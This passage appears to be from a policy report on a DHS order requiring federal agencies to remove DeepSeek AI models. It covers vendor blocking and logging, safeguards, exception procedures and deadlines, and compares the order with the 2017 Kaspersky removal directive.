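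A vendor may describe a weaker arrangement in reassuring terms. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Can’t Get Controversial Kaspersky Lab Software Off Its Networks* quotes the network equipment maker Juniper as saying in 2018 that Kaspersky's software in its older products "was not shipped nor turned on by default". Software that is off by default may already be on the machine, where any user with access to the right menu can start it, while software that was not shipped is absent until the customer installs it.

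The safest block is one that the vendor applies on its servers and neither users nor the agency's administrators can lift. The agency can test it by requesting R1 by name and checking that the service refuses. It should repeat the test after each update.

Testing the chatbot's answers cannot establish that R1 never responds, because the published tests can miss a model that handles only a few requests. Only the vendor, or the company that hosts the models for it, can see which model handled every request. The agency therefore needs their logs, preferably with a contract term that lets it or an outside assessor inspect them. Independent assessors already examine cloud services for FedRAMP, and could also check which models the product is set to use.

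### Safeguards before removal is complete

The four precautions the order encourages work best on software that contacts DeepSeek's servers. Their value for other products depends on who runs the model.

| Step | Model the agency rents from a US cloud | Model on a vendor's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring traffic | Shows ordinary connections to the cloud provider | Shows ordinary connections to the vendor |
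| Logging | Helps if the agency records prompts, answers and the model's actions | Helps only if the vendor shares its logs |
| Controlling data exfiltration | Can stop an AI agent from sending files to unapproved addresses | Can limit what the agency sends, but not what the vendor's system does with it |
| Flagging unusual activity | May catch an agent opening files it does not need | May catch the product doing so in agency systems it can access |

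Of the four steps, controls on outgoing data help most with a US-hosted model, because they limit the damage if someone hijacks an agent. None of the steps would catch insecure code or a bad answer. An agency that keeps a model for a few more weeks should also disconnect it from its tools, restrict it to public documents and have someone review the code it writes, although the order reportedly suggests none of these measures.

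DHS gave similar advice in its Acronis order, where it fits better. Acronis's backup tools have privileged access to the systems they protect, as *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* explains, so it makes sense to watch for unusual access and outgoing data. DHS seems to have used the same general list of precautions for both companies rather than writing one for AI models.

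### How exceptions work

An agency that wanted an exception had to request it in writing within 60 days after the order was issued. It had to give a "compelling justification", such as the order's effect on mission-critical functions or the national interest, and describe any other measures that would reduce the risk. CISA reviews the request and approves or rejects it in writing, according to Bot Mutiny.

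Suppose a benefits agency screens claims for fraud using a version of R1 that a vendor has trained further and runs on an American cloud. The vendor needs five months to repeat the training on another model, and without the tool the agency would have to delay payments. To make a strong request, the agency would document the delay, give a date for replacing R1, and propose to run the model without internet access while staff check every claim it flags. If the agency said only that staff preferred R1, or that switching would cost money, its request would probably fail.

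Government researchers could also plausibly ask for an exception. The accounts of the DHS order mention no general exemption for research. Read literally, the order would require CAISI, which is part of a civilian department, to delete the DeepSeek weights it tests unless it gets an exception.

Agencies must remove products immediately "or seek an Exception", so an agency that applied on time can argue that it may keep a product until CISA decides. The reported text sets no deadline for that decision and no maximum length for an exception. If CISA refuses, the agency must remove the product immediately.

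Nobody has publicly reported an agency requesting or receiving an exception. This is weak evidence that none has, because CISA sends its decisions to the requesting agency and apparently has no duty to publish them.

### Products found after the deadline

An agency that discovers a DeepSeek model in December is too late to ask for an exception under the order, because the 60-day window closed in September. The same problem will arise if a vendor adds a DeepSeek model in 2027 to a product that had none in 2026, since no agency could have asked for an exception in time.

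An agency that misses the order's window for requesting an exception may still be able to get one under the Federal Acquisition Security Council's 2021 regulations. They let an agency ask the official who issued an order for an exception to some or all of its requirements. The grounds are much the same as those in the DeepSeek order, and the regulations do not appear to set a deadline. DHS might argue that the order's specific window takes priority over the general rule, but it would be odd if the Homeland Security Secretary, who can rescind the whole order, could not grant one late exception.

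An agency in this position should apply to both CISA and the Secretary as soon as it finds the product, and explain why it could not have applied earlier. It should turn the model off while it waits, because its argument that a pending request suspends removal is much weaker after the deadline. If the agency cannot stop a critical service that uses the model, it will need an urgent answer from DHS. DHS could solve the problem for all agencies by amending the order so that the 60 days start when an agency finds the product.

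### The Kaspersky directive

DHS dealt with timing much more carefully in its Kaspersky ban. It issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01 on 13 September 2017 under a federal information security law, because FASCSA did not yet exist. CISA's *BOD 17-01* sets out three steps:

- Within 30 days, agencies had to search their systems and report which Kaspersky products they found, how many devices were affected and how they had searched.
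- Within 60 days, they had to submit a removal plan with a timeline, costs, replacement products and any security functions they would lose.
- At 90 days, they had to begin removal and then report to DHS every 30 days until they finished.

Manfra (2017), the responsible DHS official, confirmed in her testimony, *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Binding Operational Directive*, that agencies would start removal at the 90-day mark. DHS did not require them to finish by then.

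By mid-November 2017, 96 of 102 agencies had reported, and about 15% of those, or roughly 14, had found Kaspersky products. Defense Daily described the findings as preliminary. Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017) reported that many agencies had never chosen the software, which came installed on computers they had bought in bulk. The six late agencies were very small, some with six to ten people, and DHS helped them search. Nextgov's *Government Has Completed Phase Two of Kaspersky Ban* (2017) reported that every agency had completed its scan and drafted any plan it needed by the end of the month.

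In May 2018, nearly eight months after DHS issued its directive on Kaspersky, Senator Jeanne Shaheen said that all federal agencies had complied, according to The Washington Times (2018). However, the directive covered only Kaspersky-branded products and expressly excluded Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products.

Congress closed that gap with section 1634, which President Trump signed on 12 December 2017, the day the directive's removal phase began. The section covered civilian and military networks (Fortune, 2017) and gave agencies until 1 October 2018 to comply. In May 2018, officials told The Daily Beast that they could not meet the deadline. Kaspersky's code was inside routers and firewalls, and Congress had provided no money to replace them. One official expected the work to take "way longer than a year".

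Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen told senators that many outside suppliers had not known their products contained Kaspersky's code. When Senator Shaheen asked for exact figures, Nielsen promised them later that day, but The Daily Beast found that Shaheen's office still had no figures two weeks later.

In 2019, researchers at the security company Expanse still saw traffic between government networks and servers that Kaspersky controlled, according to Forbes. They attributed it mainly to American products that contained Kaspersky's tools under other names, though they thought some might come from employees' own copies. Traffic alone is not enough to determine how much came from each source, but it shows that Kaspersky's software remained on government networks despite the earlier reports of compliance.

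Mondaq traces FASCSA to the 2017 directive. But the DeepSeek order, at least as published, lacks most of the mechanisms that made the directive work.

| | Kaspersky directive | DeepSeek order |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies' products containing the banned technology | Not covered | Covered, but the extent is disputed |
| Search | Report due within 30 days | No published requirement |
| Removal plan | Due within 60 days | No published requirement |
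| Removal | Begins at 90 days | "Immediately" |
| Progress reports | Every 30 days until finished | No published requirement |
| Checks by DHS | Agency reports and independent validation | No published requirement |
| Exceptions for individual agencies | No procedure in the directive | Written request within 60 days |

DHS has therefore given agencies fewer published instructions for the harder task of finding embedded products. It could provide the missing steps in a new binding directive on DeepSeek.

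DeepSeek should be easier to remove than Kaspersky in one respect, because a vendor can often replace a model through a software update, whereas agencies had to replace some of the hardware that contained Kaspersky's code. But a US-hosted model may be harder to find, because it doesn't produce the kind of network traffic that revealed Kaspersky's software. New products will also keep arriving, because American companies are still allowed to build on DeepSeek's models for private customers. In contrast, the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky in 2024 from selling its antivirus and cybersecurity products anywhere in the United States, according to CISA.

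### Evidence that removal is complete

An inspector should start with how the agency searched, because a report that it found nothing is of little use unless it lists the systems, cloud accounts and vendors the agency checked. NASA reported in October 2017 that it had no Kaspersky products, but it had found and removed a small number since 2013. Its chief information officer, Renee Wynn, told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that NASA had previously had only a fragmented view of its network, which had more than 160,000 components.

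The inspector would then need different evidence for each product:

- **Deleted weights:** a record of the files and their hashes, and a later scan of machines and backups that finds no copies.
- **Rented models:** the rule that blocks DeepSeek in each cloud account, and a test request that the provider refused.
- **Vendor products:** a signed list of every model the product can now use, including backups, and logs from the weeks after the switch.
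- **Ended services:** proof that the accounts and access keys no longer work.
- **Products the agency has kept:** CISA's written approval, and evidence that the agency is carrying out the safeguards it proposed.

If a removal is incomplete, the most likely reason is that some vendors have not said which models they use. If an agency questioned 400 vendors and 20 never identified their models, the agency may be able to prove it removed every DeepSeek product it found, but the inspector should not yet call the removal complete.
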